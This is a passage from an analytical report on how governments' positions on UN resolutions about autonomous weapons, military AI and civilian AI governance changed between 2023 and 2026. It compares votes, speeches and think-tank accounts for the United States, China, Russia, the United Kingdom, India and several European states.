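| 2026 | 163–5–9 | 92% | – | Negotiations on an instrument |

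Higher attendance explains most of the change in the votes. In the full Assembly, 167 states voted or abstained in 2023 and 184 in 2024. The forum post attributes the rise in votes in favour, from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly, to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. These countries may simply have missed the committee vote.

The fall to 156 is equally weak evidence that support declined. Eight fewer states took part than in the 2024 committee vote, and at least one unrelated text also lost votes. The committee's yes votes for a proposed nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East fell from 175 in 2024 to 171 in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024) and its 2025 edition.

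Support may have grown even if the share of yes votes stayed steady, because a government that voted yes every time agreed to more each year. In 2023 it voted for a report, and in 2026 it voted for a call to start negotiations. None of the four texts, however, required a binding treaty.

### Who changed sides

According to Bruun and colleagues, six states voted against the resolution in December 2025 (Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and seven abstained (Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye). In 2024, the United States had voted yes and Israel had abstained.

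Only three states voted no in 2024, so at least one of the other four opponents must also have changed its vote. Burundi is the most likely, because it was the only one of the six that did not vote no in the committee in October 2026.

Bruun and colleagues suggest several causes for the American and Israeli shifts: the new American administration, growing geopolitical tension and each country's objections to the wording. The new administration explains the American vote directly, but it can explain Israel's only if Israel was following the United States. The war in Gaza is a weaker explanation for Israel's shift, because it had already lasted more than a year when Israel abstained in December 2024.

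The United States also changed its vote on military AI, supporting the first resolution in 2024 and opposing the second in 2025. The new step in the second resolution was a three-day informal meeting. The full Assembly passed the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted no. The United States said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association.

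Separate votes on two paragraphs about responsible use help show what the United States objected to. According to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), Russia and Iran both said they would vote against the paragraphs. Each paragraph then received exactly two votes against. If Russia and Iran voted as announced, the United States did not vote against either paragraph, even though it opposed the whole resolution. Its main worry was probably where a UN process might lead, as it said in its explanation.

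Russia opposed the military-AI resolution in both years, and Belarus abstained in both. Belarus told the committee that its reasons had not changed: the text lacked clear definitions and did not distinguish between different kinds of weapons. Iran abstained in 2025 because it thought it premature to say that existing law fully applies to AI, a position it also took in its written reply that year.

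Poland and Türkiye co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI but abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution the same day. They evidently saw a difference between discussing military use of AI in general and moving towards negotiations on particular weapons. Combining the votes on the two resolutions would hide that difference.

### The United States

US administrations of both parties used to support international work on AI. CSIS notes that during Donald Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under Joe Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In 2024 it led the General Assembly resolution on safe AI and signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

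In December 2024, Secretary of State Antony Blinken still wanted the Security Council to help set and "eventually enforce" international norms on AI. Trump returned to office the next month, and in February 2025 the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. According to CSIS, US officials had not explicitly rejected global governance of AI at that point. Michael Kratsios explicitly rejected it in the Security Council on 24 September.

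The United States changed its position. Its two speakers addressed the same subject in the same forum, nine months apart, and took opposite views of what international institutions should do. The change of government is the best explanation, but party alone does not fully explain the shift, because Trump's first administration had joined international initiatives. AI had also become far more important to competition with China than it was in 2020.

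The United States kept working with other governments on AI but preferred groups that it led. Tanner and colleagues report that the American-led Pax Silica initiative had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. The next month, an American official spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, whose launch the United States had not attended.

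The United States attended but did not accept UN leadership. In November 2026 it objected to a draft resolution that would have affirmed the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. It said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

The United States reversed its votes, but its policy on a weapons treaty barely changed. The Biden administration opposed a binding instrument in its 2024 reply, and the Trump administration proposed a non-binding text in November 2026. The United States could vote for the 2024 resolution while opposing a treaty because the resolution mostly provided for talks.

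US domestic policy also pointed towards fewer limits on military AI. Tanner and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. The memorandum also ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. The US government has little reason to accept a treaty that would impose restrictions similar to those it resists from its own suppliers.

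### China

In 2018, China called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons. A ban on use alone would leave countries free to develop and stockpile them. China later divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and defined the unacceptable ones narrowly by its list of five features.

China's position in 2018 may have been as narrow as its later one, because the words "fully autonomous" already excluded any weapon over which a person kept some control. It is therefore safer to say that China clarified its position than reversed it. China abstained on the autonomous-weapons resolution in December 2025 and again in committee in October 2026, so its interest in a limited ban has not led it to support early negotiations.

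On civilian AI, China has kept its aim and added a new way to pursue it. It announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025, three days after the US government published its AI plan, China published its own, which treated the UN as the main forum for AI governance. CSIS considers the plan broadly consistent with what China had said at Bletchley, in the General Assembly and in Paris.

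Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu developed the same argument in the Security Council in September 2025. He condemned "unilateralism and protectionism" and "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. He wanted governments to agree on norms and standards by consensus. CSIS notes that this would dilute American influence.

China was also preparing its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The 29 countries that signed the founding agreement are a small fraction of the UN's members, but China can influence the organisation more easily than it can influence the General Assembly.

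CSIS thinks the American withdrawal left a gap that China was ready to fill. The withdrawal helps explain why other governments listened to China, but it explains less about why China wanted a larger role, since China's 2023 initiative came well before it. Export controls are probably a more lasting cause, because they give China a reason to seek rules that guarantee access to technology whoever governs in Washington.

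### Russia, the United Kingdom and India

Russia has been the most consistent of the large powers on military questions. At the 2023 committee meeting, according to the United Nations record, its delegate announced a vote against the first autonomous-weapons resolution as a whole and against four of its paragraphs. Two years later, Russia told the committee that Geneva talks on military AI had "questionable added value" and that the Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost.

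The two resolutions dealt with different subjects, but Russia's objections were similar to those it made elsewhere. It wanted to use existing forums, thought others exaggerated the dangers, and continued to resist treaty negotiations under the weapons convention. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) reports that a few major military powers had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations before 2024. The softened mandate of November 2026 followed the same pattern.

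In July 2023, Russia rejected any oversight body above states. In November 2026, however, it introduced the draft resolution to which the United States objected. The draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI and addressed support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee, which covers economic and development questions, approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

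The two positions are compatible, because a discussion forum has no power over governments. Russia had also changed the subject from security to development, where it could expect more support from poorer countries. This was a change of tactics and emphasis more than a new belief in international control of AI. Russia told the committee that its draft did not duplicate existing work. A year earlier, one of its complaints about the military-AI talks had been that they did.

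Several states voted against the draft without turning against international cooperation on AI. The European Union had welcomed the Global Dialogue as a milestone, but Ireland, speaking for the EU, opposed the draft. It said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said their objections were mainly procedural. Mexico voted yes but asked states to respect the mandates of the panel and the dialogue.

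The United Kingdom has not changed its position on a weapons treaty. It opposed one in its 2024 reply, and in 2025 it did not join the states that said they were ready to negotiate. It co-sponsored the 2025 resolution on military AI, which is consistent with its written support for talks and new norms of behaviour.

The emphasis of British speeches on advanced AI changed. In September 2023 Oliver Dowden warned of "misalignment with human objectives", while later British speeches dealt more with peacekeeping, medicine and the scientific evidence. The change of government in July 2024 may have contributed. But the two British speeches of 2023 already differed in emphasis under the same government, so the forum and the date explain the change at least as well.

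India opposed a treaty in 2024 and has continued to stress access to technology. In June 2026, its ambassador said in a new forum that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". India had already accepted this idea in 2019, when the expert group adopted a set of principles by consensus. Bruun and colleagues quote almost the same words from those principles.

India neither opposed the 2025 autonomous-weapons resolution nor abstained on it. This does not show that India moved towards a treaty, because the resolution left the legal form open and kept the work in the expert group, the forum India preferred.

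### Closer to negotiations, and further away

Several European governments have moved towards negotiations on autonomous weapons. In their 2024 replies, Finland, France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland did not commit to a binding instrument. In September 2025 all five joined a statement by 42 parties to the weapons convention, who said they were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations" on the basis of the expert group's draft.

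A year later, more than 70 states supported the draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The two years are fairly comparable because the question stayed much the same, although the draft had changed. The 98 states that the campaign counted in November 2026 don't belong in this series, because that count concerned a binding instrument.

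France changed its position on when to negotiate, but the joint statement left open the main dispute, which is over legal form, so France's view on that may not have changed.

Belgium became more active each year. It sent no individual reply in 2024, co-sponsored the Assembly's resolution in 2025, and in November 2026 was one of the seven states that proposed negotiating a protocol within a year. Its silence in 2024 does not mean it opposed a treaty then, so its position may not have changed.

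Argentina moved in the opposite direction. It co-sponsored a draft sixth protocol to the weapons convention in May 2023 and still supported a treaty in its 2024 reply. But it did not join the 42 states in September 2025, and it abstained on both the autonomous-weapons and military-AI resolutions that December.

Javier Milei became Argentina's president in December 2023, before the country sent its reply, so his election alone does not explain the timing. Closer alignment with the United States fits the timing better. Argentina joined Pax Silica in June 2026, and in November it was the only country to vote with the United States and Israel against a resolution on trade. This evidence is circumstantial, and Argentina could have had its own objections to the 2025 texts.

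One explanation for the growing interest in negotiations is the use of these weapons in war. Deen (2026) writes in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that their deployment in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars triggered the call for a treaty. Governments were proposing treaties before several of those conflicts began, so "triggered" is too strong, but recent wars may have made the subject more urgent. Activists cited in the Associated Press story published by ABC News say that drones able to strike targets independently are already used in a few conflict zones, but not widely.

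War can also make a government less willing to accept limits. A country under attack may want any weapon that makes up for a shortage of soldiers, and its neighbours may start to prepare for the same situation. Poland may have abstained in 2025 for this reason, or because it objected to the wording.

The expert group's timetable explains the dates better. By September 2025 governments had a detailed draft to discuss, and the group's mandate was due to end the following year. Bruun and colleagues describe growing pressure on the group to succeed before the November 2026 review conference. A government that had found the idea of a treaty too vague to support in 2024 could now read most of what the treaty might contain.

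Advances in AI probably also added to the sense of urgency. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press in November 2026. But Brazil had wanted a treaty for years, so his remark explains its impatience, not why other governments changed their positions.

### Mentions of catastrophe

The Security Council is the best place to compare positions over time because it held formal meetings on AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In July 2023, three of its fifteen members (China, Ecuador and Mozambique) warned that people could lose control of AI in general. In December 2024, only South Korea clearly gave this warning.

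Half of the Council's ten elected members change each year, so part of the difference could come from the change in membership. Ten countries spoke at both meetings: the five permanent members, Ecuador, Japan, Malta, Mozambique and Switzerland. Among these ten, the number of clear warnings fell from three in 2023 to none in 2024. Russia's remark in 2024 that AI must not "dominate human beings" could be counted as a clear warning, which would make the 2024 number one. South Korea was not a member in 2023, so its 2024 warning does not show that its view had changed.

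AI systems improved a great deal between the two meetings, but governments did not give more warnings in 2024, so the systems' abilities were probably not the main influence on their speeches. The timing of the 2023 meeting may have mattered more, since it took place during intense public debate about extinction and shortly before the Bletchley summit. The guest experts were also more alarmed in 2023, but they probably had little effect on the governments that spoke after them, because delegations usually prepare their speeches in advance.

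China and Mozambique changed their emphasis in 2024, but neither said its earlier warning had been wrong. The governments may still have been worried even though they gave fewer warnings.

The September 2025 meeting is harder to compare because it was an open debate. South Korea told the First Committee that around 80 states and observers had taken part. In 2023, three of fifteen speeches contained a warning. At that rate, 80 speakers would give 16 warnings, so ten warnings would be more than three times the 2023 count but would come from a smaller share of speakers.

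CSIS reports that other countries repeatedly expressed concern about the risks that Kratsios dismissed in that debate. He had dismissed concerns about social equity, the climate and existential risk, and CSIS does not separate these subjects, so its account does not show how many governments feared a catastrophe caused by AI.

In November 2023, the United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm from AI. Kratsios's dismissal of existential risk shows that the American position had since changed. The dangers had not become less plausible in the meantime, judging by the Scientific Panel's later warning about methods of control. The change of government explains the reversal much better than any new evidence about AI does.

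The General Assembly's annual debate would give a broader picture, because leaders of almost every country speak and choose their own subjects. The 2023 debate included the Israeli and British warnings about loss of control, but two speeches from one year cannot establish a trend. The Global Dialogue could eventually provide another series of statements to compare over time, but it has met only once.
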